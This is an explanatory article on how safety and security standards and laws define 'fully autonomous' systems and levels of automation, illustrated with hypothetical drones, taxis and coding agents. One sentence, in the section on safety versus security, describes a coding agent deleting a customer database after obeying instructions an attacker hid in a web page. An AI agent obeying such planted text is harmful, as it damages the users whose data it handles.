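# Fully autonomous systems: how safety and security standards define them and set levels of autonomy

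## Automation, autonomy and the documents that define them

Companies, regulators and engineers call machines and software "fully autonomous" when they do a job without a person running them. The label is applied to driverless taxis that carry passengers within a single city. It is also applied to driverless metro trains, which run on a closed track and start, stop and open their doors with nobody in a cab, and to coding agents that read a bug report, rewrite the program and run the tests while the user is away. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, without a person directing each step. The rules for taxis, trains and software do not share a definition of full autonomy, so a system that qualifies under one document can fail to qualify under another.

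A system's classification determines which rules apply, who is responsible and what evidence the maker must provide. If a car's software needs a person ready to take the wheel, that person may have to answer for a crash, and the maker must show that an ordinary driver can take over in time. If the driver's seat is empty, responsibility has to fall on a company, which must show that the software can drive without human help. *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a page on roboticlab.eu's engineering wiki, says that a level of autonomy sets an "expectation function", which states whether a human or a machine is responsible for sensing, deciding and acting under given conditions. Certification, licensing and liability then build on that statement.

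### Two words that people swap

Automation means a machine carrying out all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), a paper on dividing work between people and software, uses a definition from earlier research that also includes partial replacement of a human function. Cruise control and washing machines are both examples of automation.

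Autonomy is harder to define than automation. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and it first described self-governing cities and people. Applied to machines, it roughly means acting independently of people, but writers disagree about what that independence requires. Frizell et al. (2024), in a paper for a naval architects' conference, treat autonomy as a subset of automation. By their definitions, an automated machine carries out a set process as programmed and needs no human intervention in normal conditions. An autonomous machine also has enough artificial intelligence to make decisions and adapt when its surroundings change.

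A driverless metro train that follows a fixed program can be classified differently depending on the definition used. It is only automated if autonomy requires more than following a fixed program, but highly autonomous if the sole criterion is whether a person takes part in running it.

SAE International, the engineering society whose document J3016 supplies the usual vocabulary for automated driving, advises against using the term "autonomous". ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains that even a very self-sufficient vehicle relies on communication and cooperation with outside entities. SAE's Nicols gave Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022) a different reason, that the word suggests a vehicle with its own ideas about what it wants to do. Because the word can imply either independence or will, a claim of autonomy means little until the speaker names the document whose definition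 applies.

### Task, supervision, approval, fallback, operating conditions

Five plainer ideas do most of the work in the standards.

Someone has to decide what a task includes, and that decision affects whether a machine can be said to do it without help. A dishwasher washes dishes by itself, but a person still has to clear the table, scrape the plates, choose the program and put the dishes away. If "doing the dishes" includes those steps, the dishwasher does only part of the task. Makers who want a high autonomy rating therefore have a reason to define the task narrowly.

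Supervision means a person watching the system while it runs, ready to step in at once. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a report for the US National Research Council, gives the elevator operator as the simplest case. When the doors start to close automatically and the operator sees a passenger coming, the operator pushes the "door open" button. The report's own term, supervisory control, is broader and covers a five-step cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Supervision in the narrow sense covers only monitoring and intervening. Someone who sets up a job in the morning and reads the results at night has therefore not supervised it, though they have planned it, instructed the computer and perhaps learned from the result.

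Approval is a person's consent, which the system must have before it takes a given action. For example, a banking app may not send money until the customer taps "confirm". Approval can occur without supervision, as when a user sets the coding agent to ask before every command and then answers from a phone, half paying attention. A user who lets the agent run freely but watches the screen, ready to press the stop key, is supervising it without approving its actions, and the user at lunch is doing neither.

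Fallback covers what happens, and who must act, when the system fails or meets conditions it cannot handle. When a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under a sofa, it does part of the fallback by switching off its motor and beeping, and its owner does the rest by pulling it out. In driving, the stable state that ends a fallback, such as being stopped on the shoulder, is called a "minimal risk condition".

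Operating conditions are the circumstances in which the makers intended the system to work. A robot lawnmower may cut a dry, fairly level lawn inside a boundary wire but be useless on a wet slope. Driving standards use the term operational design domain (ODD) for the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the designers built the system. The taxi's city is part of its ODD.

A description of what a system does in normal operation is weak evidence of how far it can do without people. Bainbridge (1983) described process plants in which normal running and shut-down may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions stay manual. Such a plant appears to run itself when all is well, but it needs operators when the process stops behaving predictably. Bainbridge saw an irony in this, because the designer may have automated the plant out of a belief that operators are unreliable.

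### Who writes the documents, and what force they have

The definitions sit in documents of quite different standing, and a good deal of confusion about "official" levels comes from treating them alike.

| Kind of document | What it contains | Who writes or issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary standard | Definitions and categories, with no demands on the product | Committees of experts at bodies such as SAE International or ISO, the International Organization for Standardization | None of its own; a law or contract can give it force by citing it |
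| Technical standard | Requirements and tests, such as the greatest force with which an elevator door may close | Similar committees, usually with members from manufacturers, test laboratories and government | Voluntary, until a law, a regulator or a customer insists on it |
| Regulation | Duties and prohibitions | Legislatures, and agencies using powers that a legislature gave them | Binding, with penalties |
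| Type approval | Official approval of a design before sale | A government authority, after checking the design and testing samples | Where the law requires it, the maker cannot sell the product without it |
| Non-binding security guidance | Advice on preventing and limiting attacks, including recent advice on AI agents | Mostly government cybersecurity agencies | No direct legal force, though a buyer, insurer or court may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care |

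Unlike the other entries in the table, which are texts that apply to many designs, type approval is a decision about one design. Once an authority has approved a type of vehicle, the manufacturer can build thousands of copies without bringing each one in for the same tests. European countries approve cars this way, while in the United States manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards.

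SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016) is a vocabulary standard designated a "Recommended Practice". It first appeared in January 2014, and the 2021 edition runs to 41 pages. A regulator that adopts this vocabulary agrees to use the same words as the engineers, but that does not turn a recommended practice into a legal duty. Roboticlab.eu therefore overstates the status of the SAE levels when it describes them as the "officially applicable standardization in the United States", based on a decision by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. If a legislature writes one of the levels into a law, for example as a condition for a permit, the definition binds people subject to that law and remains a recommendation everywhere else.

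Anyone checking a claim of full autonomy therefore has to find out what kind of document supports it. When a maker says its product meets the definition in a vocabulary standard, the buyer learns what the maker believes the product does. A type approval means an outside authority has examined the design against binding rules, though those rules may not include the word "autonomous".

The documents also differ in the kind of harm they address. Safety concerns accidental harm, and security concerns deliberate attack. The same collision can result from a safety failure, if low sun blinds the taxi's camera and the taxi brakes late, or from a security failure, if someone breaks into the company's network and sends the taxi false commands. Similarly, a coding agent might delete a customer database because it misread its instructions (a safety failure) or because an attacker hid instructions in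 a web page that the agent read (a security failure).

Safety and security require different evidence. A long record of uneventful trips is useful evidence about accidents if future trips resemble past ones, but it is much weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker looks for situations that the record does not contain. Security guidance belongs in a discussion of autonomy because when fewer people watch a system or approve its actions, fewer are there to notice either kind of failure.

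### Ten steps from the sea floor

Numbered levels of automation predate driverless cars and go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers might share the remote control of underwater vehicles. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors, and often mechanical arms, that a person operates from a distance. At the time, divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and nobody could build a robot that could do one-off repairs on the seabed alone, so the practical question was how much of the job to give to a computer.

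Their answer was a ten-step scale. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, it was meant to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it, but according to the book, the scale in the original report was never intended to provide that guidance.

The scale exists in several wordings. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, a NASA paper on crewed spacecraft by Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, reproduces the version from another of Sheridan's books. At step 1 the computer offers no help and the human does everything. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At step 6 it allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At step 10 it "decides everything and acts autonomously, ignoring the human".

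If the operator falls asleep at step 5, the arm doesn't move, because the computer is still waiting for approval. At step 6, the arm moves once the time to object runs out. Step 6 is also the last at which a person can stop an action before it starts. From step 7 upward the computer acts first, and the steps differ only in whether and when the human is told.

The wording of the scale's top step varies slightly between sources. In one version, the computer ignores people altogether. In *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018), it makes and implements the decision if it "feels it should", and informs the human only if it "feels this is warranted". Under both wordings, nobody approves the action, nobody can veto it, and nobody has a right to be told. The scale therefore already included a computer that acts without human involvement when the machines in question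 were underwater mechanical arms.

Proud and colleagues noticed that the ten steps don't all measure the same thing: steps 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision, while steps 5 to 9 concern how the system carries it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens had already proposed a refinement in 2000, dividing the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it. Proud's team at NASA wrote a separate eight-level scale for each of four similar functions. A flight computer could then be at level 8 for gathering data, where it filters everything and displays nothing to the crew, and at level 3 for acting, where it waits for their approval. A single number for the whole spacecraft would hide this difference, which matters to astronauts. The team also warned that level 5 for one function does not carry the same costs or training needs as level 5 for another.

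Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, made a more basic criticism of the ten-step scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he called it "mind-limiting" because it can represent only situations in which more automation means less human control. He proposed measuring the two separately and argued that designers should aim for high levels of both. An elevator, for example, now runs its motor, brakes and doors without an operator, but the passenger still picks the floor and can press "door open". No position on a single scale from human to computer control describes that arrangement very well.

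## Describing the system before giving it a level

A description of the system should come before any published scale, because people who start with the scale tend to argue about which number sounds right. The description records what the system does, under what conditions, and what people still do around it. It rarely needs more than half a page.

A hypothetical drone inspects a road bridge for cracks. Its scores further on are also hypothetical. The drone sits in a box beside the bridge, flies along the spans taking photographs and picks out marks that may be cracks. To get a sharper picture of a mark, it has to fly within two metres of the concrete, and an engineer in an office must tap "yes" on a screen before each close approach.

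The thing to describe is one function in one mode of use, because the answers usually differ from one part of a product's work to another. On its route along the spans the drone asks nobody for permission, and near the concrete it asks every time. A workable rule is to start a fresh description whenever one of the answers changes partway through the job. J3016 does something similar for cars by attaching its levels to driving features instead of whole vehicles, and a coding agent that edits files freely but asks before deleting them needs two descriptions for the same reason. For the drone's close approach, the description might look like this:

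| Entry | Question | Close approach |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Which function, in which mode? | Flying within two metres of the concrete to photograph a suspected crack |
| Operating conditions | Where and when does the maker intend it to work? | This bridge, in daylight and dry weather, with wind below 8 metres per second |
| Goals | Who chooses what it should achieve? | The engineer names the spans to inspect; the drone proposes the marks |
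| Supervision | Who watches, ready to step in at once? | Nobody |
| Approval | Which actions wait for consent, and what happens if no answer comes? | Every close approach; after two minutes of silence the drone skips the mark |
| Failure | Who acts when something goes wrong? | The drone backs away and flies to its box; if it cannot, it lands and a road crew fetches it |

Operating conditions belong in the description because independence depends on them. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a home thermostat, which does its small task well by itself but was never meant to work outdoors in Antarctica. Goals need their own entry because some writers treat them as central to autonomy. Michael Luck and co-authors, cited in the same article, wanted to define autonomy as the ability to generate one's own goals. The drone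 would not meet that definition, since an engineer tells it which spans to inspect.

The approval entry has to state what the drone does if the engineer doesn't answer, as well as what it does if the engineer approves. The drone as described waits for approval, which puts it at step 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale. If it instead flew in after two minutes without an answer, the engineer would have only a chance to object, and the drone would be at step 6.

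What a machine can do is also separate from what it is allowed to do. Bradshaw and colleagues call the first self-sufficiency and the second self-directedness. The early Mars rovers had advanced capabilities for acting on their own, but a large team of engineers micromanaged them because NASA did not fully trust them and a mistake would have been very expensive. Likewise, the bridge drone may be able to fly close without hitting anything but still need permission to do so. A test flight shows only what the drone can do, so an assessor also has to check its settings and the operator's rules to find out what it is allowed to do.

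### Scoring four functions separately

The close approach, which the table still shows as one act, involves all four functions in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). For the drone, gathering information means pointing the camera and reading the position sensors. Analysing it means working out that a dark line is probably a crack and not a water stain. Deciding means choosing whether to go closer, and acting means flying the drone.

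The model was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. The paper stresses that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The bridge engineer, for instance, no longer looks for cracks but has to judge from a blurry photograph whether a mark deserves a closer look. Someone classifying a system can use the model to identify which part of the work a person still does.

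On a scale from 1, where a person does all of a function, to 10, where the drone does, the scores might be:

| Function | Flight along the spans | Close approach |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 9 | 9 |
| Analysing it | 8 | 8 |
| Deciding | 9 | 5 |
| Acting | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 9 | 8 |

The 5 for deciding comes directly from the ten-step scale, while the other scores are rougher judgements. The average for the close approach is 8, and at step 8 of the same scale the computer acts by itself and tells the human only if asked. The drone needs the engineer's consent each time it flies up to the concrete, but a reader who saw only the average would conclude that it can do so without consent.

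Averaging over the whole flight obscures the approval even more. If an hour-long flight includes 12 close approaches of one minute each, the time-weighted score is (48 × 9 + 12 × 8) / 60 = 8.8, which rounds to 9.

Assessors can reasonably disagree about where to count an approval. In this table it falls under deciding. Proud's team at NASA counted it under acting, which would move the low score down a row. Either choice works if the assessor states it.

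### Mission, surroundings and human independence

A score for each function leaves out how hard the job is. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) tried to include this difficulty in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored the working group of American government laboratories, military users and contractors that produced the framework. They pointed out that needing nobody during a wash cycle does not by itself make a washing machine highly autonomous. ALFUS therefore places a system on three axes.

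Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and decisions, the amount of cooperation with other machines and how much planning happens during the mission. Environmental complexity covers terrain, weather, obstacles and radio interference. One proposed measure of it is the number of moves open to the machine divided by the number that would serve its purpose. This ratio is 1 in a flat, empty field, where every move works, and infinite where no move works. Human independence depends on how much of the mission time operators spend interacting with the machine, how much of the plan people wrote beforehand and how detailed their commands are. Commands can range from assigning a whole mission to controlling individual motors.

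In ALFUS, "autonomy level" refers only to human independence, and the other two axes describe the context. An ant and a robot vehicle that both operate without people might share the top level, although they do very different things in very different places.

To produce the scores, an assessor picks the metrics that apply, breaks the mission into subtasks, scores the smallest ones and averages those scores level by level until the whole mission has a score on each axis. In the working group's example, moving to a standoff position, which is part of a reconnaissance mission, gets 6 on a metric with weight 1 and 8 on a metric with weight 1.2. The combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8.

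This calculation divides by the number of metrics, whereas a weighted average usually divides by the sum of the weights, 2.2, which would give 7.1. With these weights, two perfect 10s would combine to make 11. Huang and colleagues had not settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, and elsewhere in the document they allow only weights of zero and one for the time being. They had also yet to define many of the scales. ALFUS is more convincing as a list of things to ask about a system than as a way to measure its autonomy.

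The group recognized that averages can mislead. A vehicle that perceives its surroundings poorly can't carry out clever tactics, however good its tactical software, so in that case the group recommends using the lower of the two scores.

Their summary table describes some of the levels from 0 to 10. At level 4 for human independence, a person approves decisions, provides tactical goals and interacts with the machine for 36 to 65 percent of the time. At level 7, the machine informs people, who provide strategic goals and interact with it for 6 to 35 percent of the time. The bridge drone has features of both levels. If each approval takes the engineer 20 seconds, the 12 approvals take four minutes of the hour, or just under 7 percent, which fits level 7. But the engineer approves decisions, which fits level 4. Time is a poor guide here because even a quick approval determines whether the drone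 goes near the bridge. Level 4 is the better score for the close approach, and level 7 is reasonable for the rest of the flight.

| Axis | Flight along the spans | Close approach |
|---|---|---|
| Mission complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Environmental complexity | 4 | 7 |
| Human independence | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The environmental score rises near the concrete because wind swirls around the piers, the deck blocks satellite signals and a small error can cause a collision. This rise exactly offsets the effect of the engineer's approval on the average, so the two averages are the same. Huang and colleagues raised the same problem with different numbers. They asked whether a design scoring 5 on every axis offers a capability comparable to one scoring 2 for mission, 5 for environment and 8 for independence, since both add up to 15. They left the question open but reported a general consensus in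 the group that a single index was over-simplified.

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume I* (Huang, 2008) reports that the working group later formed a subcommittee of SAE's committee on unmanned systems. The group's vocabulary remains in SAE International's *Unmanned Systems Terminology Based on the ALFUS Framework* (2025), a recommended practice that SAE reaffirmed in 2019 and "stabilized" in June 2025, meaning that it no longer reviews the text regularly. The document defines terms but does not replace the scoring method, so anyone who quotes an ALFUS score today is probably relying on the unfinished metrics of 2007.

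### The case against levels

The ALFUS group doubted that one number could sum up a system. A Defense Science Board task force advising the US Secretary of Defense went further in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommending that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy.

The task force reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers. A set of levels implies that a vehicle can stay at one level for an entire mission. In practice, several functions run at once, some with a person involved and some without, and the mix changes during the mission. The task force also thought that levels had led developers to focus on the machine and neglect the people working with it. The resulting designs were brittle, and the military needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

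It added that people supervise all autonomous systems to some degree. Supervision in this very broad sense would include the engineer choosing the bridge drone's spans in the morning, even though nobody watches the drone while it flies.

Instead of levels, the task force proposed asking three questions about each design: who in the chain of command uses each capability, how the division of work changes over the mission, and what the design gives up for what it gains. For example, a drone that plans the best possible route for expected conditions may perform badly in unexpected ones. These questions are useful to a designer, but the answers don't sort systems into categories.

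Bradshaw and colleagues responded to the task force's report with an article giving seven further reasons for distrusting levels. One is that levels don't always form an order. It can be unclear which of two arrangements is higher, and a machine may be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness, like a drone that crashes often but never requests permission. Another is that autonomy depends on the task and the context, so the same number may mean different things for machines doing different work. Other reasons concern design, such as the complaint that levels give little guidance to people building software. The article quotes the task force at length and shares its view, so the two shouldn't count as independent findings. Both rest more on professional experience than on measurement.

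Researchers have also argued about whether these models predict anything. David Kaber of North Carolina State University questioned frameworks of types and levels of automation in the opening article of a journal's special issue, summarised in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's critique, citing twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control in which human factors models had been little use for predicting performance. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the approach and argued that both simpler and more elaborate versions could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

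This dispute counts against the four-function model as much as the ten-step scale, since both are the kind of framework Kaber questioned. It matters if the scores are used to predict how well the engineer and the drone will work together, but much less if they only record who does what.

### Why a regulator may still want a threshold

An official has to decide, yes or no, whether the bridge drone may fly without a pilot on site, and should give the next applicant with a similar drone the same answer. A law can name a level as the cut-off, and applicants can check their drones against it. Huang and colleagues made a similar case for military buyers, suggesting that levels could express the minimum a buyer requires. They also wanted to explain autonomy in a way that decision makers would easily understand. The law would have to name the scale as well as the level because, as War on the Rocks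 observed, different writers' levels of autonomy rarely agree.

This is a good reply, and the task force's objections mostly don't address it, because they concern the use of levels as a roadmap for design. But it supports a simple threshold, which need not be based on an average. Suppose a rule required a pilot on site for any drone that averages more than 8 across the four functions. The bridge drone averages exactly 8 in its close approach, so it would not need one. Its maker could stop requiring the engineer's approval, which raises deciding from 5 to 7, and have a person help sort the photographs, which lowers analysing from 8 to 6. The average would still be 8, so the rule would still not require a pilot, even though the drone would now fly up to the concrete without anyone's approval.

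A rule based on the lowest score would do better, because the 5 would stand out. But it wouldn't tell the official which function the 5 belonged to, and a person who helps to read photographs can't replace one who can keep the drone away from the bridge. The safest threshold refers to an entry in the description and requires the operator to have a pilot on site unless a person approves every flight within two metres of a structure. An official can check that against the drone's settings and logs without using a scale. If the law uses a published level instead, the official should ask for the description along with the number.

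## What "fully autonomous" means in the main standards

Whether the bridge drone is "fully autonomous" depends on which definition is used. The published definitions disagree mainly because standards committees apply "fully" to different quantities. Some use it for how much of the job the machine does, and others for the range of conditions in which it works or for how little human involvement there is.

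### Five questions to ask about a definition

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Must the system do the whole task, and where does the task begin and end?
2. Must it work in all conditions, or only in those its makers chose?
3. Must it run without supervision?
4. Must it handle its own fallback, with no person expected to take over?
5. Must it be free to change its own goals?

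Each answer is "yes", "no" or "not stated", based on the definition alone rather than on any product. The "not stated" answers are worth recording because a manufacturer and a regulator can interpret the same omission in opposite ways.

A system can meet some of these requirements but not others. A robot lawnmower cuts the whole lawn unsupervised while its owner is at work, but it works only on fairly dry grass inside its boundary wire, and the owner has to lift it out when it gets stuck in a rut. It would count as fully autonomous under a definition that requires only doing the whole task without supervision, but not under one that also requires working in all conditions or providing its own fallback.

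The questions also show when a document doesn't follow its own definition. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI products, has four levels of autonomy. At the top level, the product "acts fully autonomously under all conditions", including errors and unexpected events. People only decide whether to use it and perhaps give it a setup command, such as a destination. The answers are therefore "yes" for the task, conditions, supervision and fallback, but "no" for goals, since a person still chooses the destination. The catalogue lists the robot vacuum cleaner as an example at this level, but a vacuum that gets stuck under a sofa needs its owner's help. It belongs one level lower, where the product operates without help in normal conditions and people step in when something goes wrong.

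By contrast, a definition quoted in the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) allows limits on conditions. It describes a fully autonomous machine as one that accomplishes its assigned mission "within a defined scope", without human intervention, while adapting to its surroundings. The lawnmower arguably meets this definition as long as it doesn't get stuck.

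### ISO/IEC 22989 puts autonomy above full automation

The most unusual definition is in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote as a vocabulary for other AI standards.

In this vocabulary, a system is automated if it "functions without human intervention" under specified conditions, as a driverless metro train does. It is autonomous only if it is also "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system "operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight" is called heteronomous, the opposite of autonomous. The standard defines even an AI agent as an automated entity rather than an autonomous one.

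It also arranges systems in seven levels. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, a paper on risk assessment, reproduces them from the 2021 text of the standard, a year before publication. In slightly simpler words, they are:

| Class | Level | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Heteronomous | No automation | Nothing by itself; the operator fully controls it |
| Heteronomous | Assistance | Helps an operator |
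| Heteronomous | Partial automation | Runs some sub-functions by itself while an outside agent stays in control |
| Heteronomous | Conditional automation | Keeps up a specific performance while an outside agent stands ready to take over |
| Heteronomous | High automation | Performs parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| Heteronomous | Full automation | Performs its entire mission without outside intervention |
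| Autonomous | Autonomy | Can change its domain of use or its goals without outside intervention, control or oversight |

These levels are safer to cite by name than by number. There are seven, but the paper's prose numbers them from 0 to 7, which would make eight. If the seven are counted from 0, full automation is level 5 and autonomy is level 6.

Each level up to full automation gives the machine more of the work, but the step from there to autonomy is of a different kind. A lawnmower that cut the grass all summer without help would be fully automated, and cutting the grass better would not make it autonomous. It would become autonomous if it could decide to mow the neighbour's lawn as well (a new domain of use) or to let the grass grow into a meadow (a new goal), and nobody could overrule it. In this standard, "autonomous" is not a measure of quality, so a maker who uses the word to mean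 that a product is dependable has picked the wrong level.

Specialists also have trouble with the ISO/IEC definition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites it as an example of defining autonomy by the absence of human oversight, but the definition also requires that the system be able to change its goals or domain of use. The paper later separates the degree of supervision from autonomy as a capability. Its capability scale ends with systems that modify or replicate themselves, so its concept of autonomy is closer to ISO/IEC's than its summary suggests.

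"Outside" control can come from something other than a person. ISO/IEC (2023), a draft specification on keeping AI systems controllable, defines a controller as an authorized human "or another external agent". A warehouse robot that takes orders from a fleet computer is therefore under external control even when no people are in the building, unless the assessor counts the computer as part of the system. The assessor has to decide what the system includes before judging whether it is under external control.

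Some systems don't clearly fit either class. A lawnmower that can't change its goals isn't autonomous, but if nobody can reach it or switch it off, the definition of "heteronomous" doesn't clearly fit either, because nobody intervenes, controls or oversees it. The draft specification resolves this by counting systems with no external control as heteronomous. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* reaches the same result by treating rules that people defined or validated as enough outside constraint. Under both approaches, the lawnmower stays at the level of full automation.

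That paper classifies every AI system of its day as heteronomous, arguing mainly that people choose the learning algorithm, the training data and the task, so a program that derives rules from data still works within limits that people set. This argument fits the standard, but the paper also brings in Kant, free will and consciousness, which go well beyond what the standard requires. Under the standard, a program without consciousness would count as autonomous if it could replace its assigned goal with another without oversight.

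The paper's conclusion also predates today's AI agents, which choose intermediate goals on the way to an assigned one. For example, a coding agent told to fix a bug may decide to upgrade a library first. The definition doesn't specify whether an intermediate goal counts as a "goal". It is more sensible to count only the assigned goal, because otherwise almost any program that plans would reach the top level.

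### A European law uses the same word differently

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "autonomy" more broadly, to mean some independence from human involvement, which even a spam filter has. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" to the 2019 definition of an AI system by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The matching note in ISO/IEC 22989 uses "varying levels of automation" instead. Reading the Act with ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy would limit it to machines that rewrite their own goals and exclude nearly everything it covers.

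Europe has accepted both senses of "autonomy". In June 2023, its standards bodies adopted the ISO/IEC text unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 22989 (2023), so the word could have either meaning in a compliance report for an AI product sold there.

The 2022 wording still applies at the end of 2026. BSI, the British standards body, lists the 2022 edition as current but under review. National standards bodies finished voting on draft Amendment 1 (2025) on 18 November 2025, and its European entry lists a publication date of March 2027. DIN (2025), the German standards body, says the amendment adds terms for generative AI, so it probably won't affect the definition of autonomy. ISO and IEC registered a second amendment in October 2025 without stating its subject. A contract that relies on these definitions should name the edition.

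### In robotics, autonomy means doing the assigned job

ISO's robotics vocabulary, ISO 8373, uses "autonomy" to mean roughly what ISO/IEC 22989 calls "automation". Its 2021 edition defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing", without human intervention. Because the definition requires sensing, a machine that only follows a timer is not autonomous. A robot vacuum that navigates around furniture is autonomous under ISO 8373 but only automated under ISO/IEC 22989.

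ISO 8373 doesn't define "fully autonomous". The 1994 edition introduced the phrase "degree of autonomy", but according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the phrase wasn't properly defined until a 2017 IEC report on medical equipment. That report recommends describing the degree of autonomy through four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result.

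IEEE 1872, a 2015 Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) standard that sets out robotics concepts and how they relate, defines "fully autonomous robot" as a role that a robot plays in a given task. A robot has this role when it solves the task without human intervention while adapting to its surroundings. A robot that only follows a script has the role of an "automated robot". Because the role depends on the task, the same robot can be fully autonomous in one task and not in another. The bridge drone, for example, is fully autonomous when it flies along the spans and semi-autonomous when it requests permission to approach the concrete.

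The IEEE wording closely resembles the definition that the National Academies quote from ALFUS, a vocabulary for unmanned systems. ALFUS defines autonomy as an ability to achieve goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system, according to bidt's *autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute. ISO/IEC 22989, by contrast, requires an autonomous machine to be able to replace the goals it was given.

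The BSI (2024) lexicon for drones and other new aircraft defines autonomy as a characteristic represented by a scale of human oversight and control. Even a remotely piloted drone has a low position on this scale, so telling a buyer only that a drone "has autonomy" gives them almost no information.

### Six documents compared

The table compares six documents on the five questions. Level 5 is SAE's top level of driving automation. UL 4600 is an American standard for arguing that a product is safe without a human driver supervising it. The last three rows cover an EU regulation, a British act and a US Department of Defense directive. "Yes" means the term requires the feature.

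| Document and term | Whole task? | All conditions? | No supervision? | No human fallback? | Free to change goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, "autonomy" | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, when it changes its goals or domain | Not stated | Yes, or its domain of use |
| SAE J3016, Level 5, "full driving automation" | Yes, all the driving | Yes, wherever a typical driver could manage | Yes | Yes | No |
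| UL 4600, "autonomous" product | Yes, all the driving if it is a vehicle | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU Regulation 2019/2144, "fully automated vehicle" | Yes, all the driving | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024, travelling "autonomously" | Yes, control of the vehicle | No | Yes | No, a person may have to take over after a warning | No |
| US Directive 3000.09, "autonomous weapon system" | Yes, selecting and engaging targets | No | No | No | No |

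The documents differ in every column. They are most alike on the task, though each defines its own. The weapons directive covers only selecting and engaging targets, so people can plan the mission, launch the weapon and steer it to the target area without changing whether it counts as autonomous.

Whether a supervised system counts as autonomous depends on the purpose of the document defining it. Under the US directive, a weapon that picks and attacks its own targets is autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it. Under the British act, a car doesn't travel autonomously if someone is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. The directive exists to put weapons under review and control, so a broad definition is the cautious choice. The British act relieves the person in the driver's seat of responsibility for how the car drives, so a narrow definition is more cautious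 there.

Only ISO/IEC 22989 requires freedom to change goals, though some writers on weapons also want to take it into account. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) first defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. It then adds the level of autonomy, including any ability of the weapon to rewrite its own programming or goals, as a refinement for when it is needed. Lawmakers could use the refined definition to identify weapons that would probably be illegal to use and ban them in advance. The paper also quotes the engineer Panos Antsaklis, who sees autonomy as always relative to certain goals. On that view, a claim that a system is autonomous is incomplete unless the goal is specified.

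### A driverless taxi in one city

In a hypothetical taxi service, a passenger picks the destination, the software does all the driving and the front seats are empty. The company runs the cars in only one city and not in heavy snow. On about one trip in fifty, the software can't interpret something, such as a road worker waving traffic through a red light, and sends a request to a person in an office for guidance on which way to go. The software keeps driving after the person answers, so this is remote assistance, not remote driving. Nobody watches the car between requests. If a part fails, the car pulls over by itself.

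In the EU, this taxi is a fully automated vehicle because it is built to "move autonomously without any driver supervision". The EU's technical rules expressly include passenger vehicles that serve a predefined area. The taxi also travels autonomously under the British act, which doesn't use the word "fully", because its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Under UL 4600, the taxi would be an autonomous product, and the company's safety argument would have to cover the office staff and the radio link between them and the taxi.

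SAE does not class the taxi as fully autonomous and places it at Level 4, "high driving automation". According to *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), the system does all the driving at both Level 4 and Level 5 and expects no user to respond to a request for help, but only at Level 5 is its performance "unconditional". The city limits and the snow rule are conditions, so the taxi would stay at Level 4 even with a perfect record inside the city. J3016 uses "cooperative" rather than "autonomous" for a vehicle that depends on outside entities for important functions.

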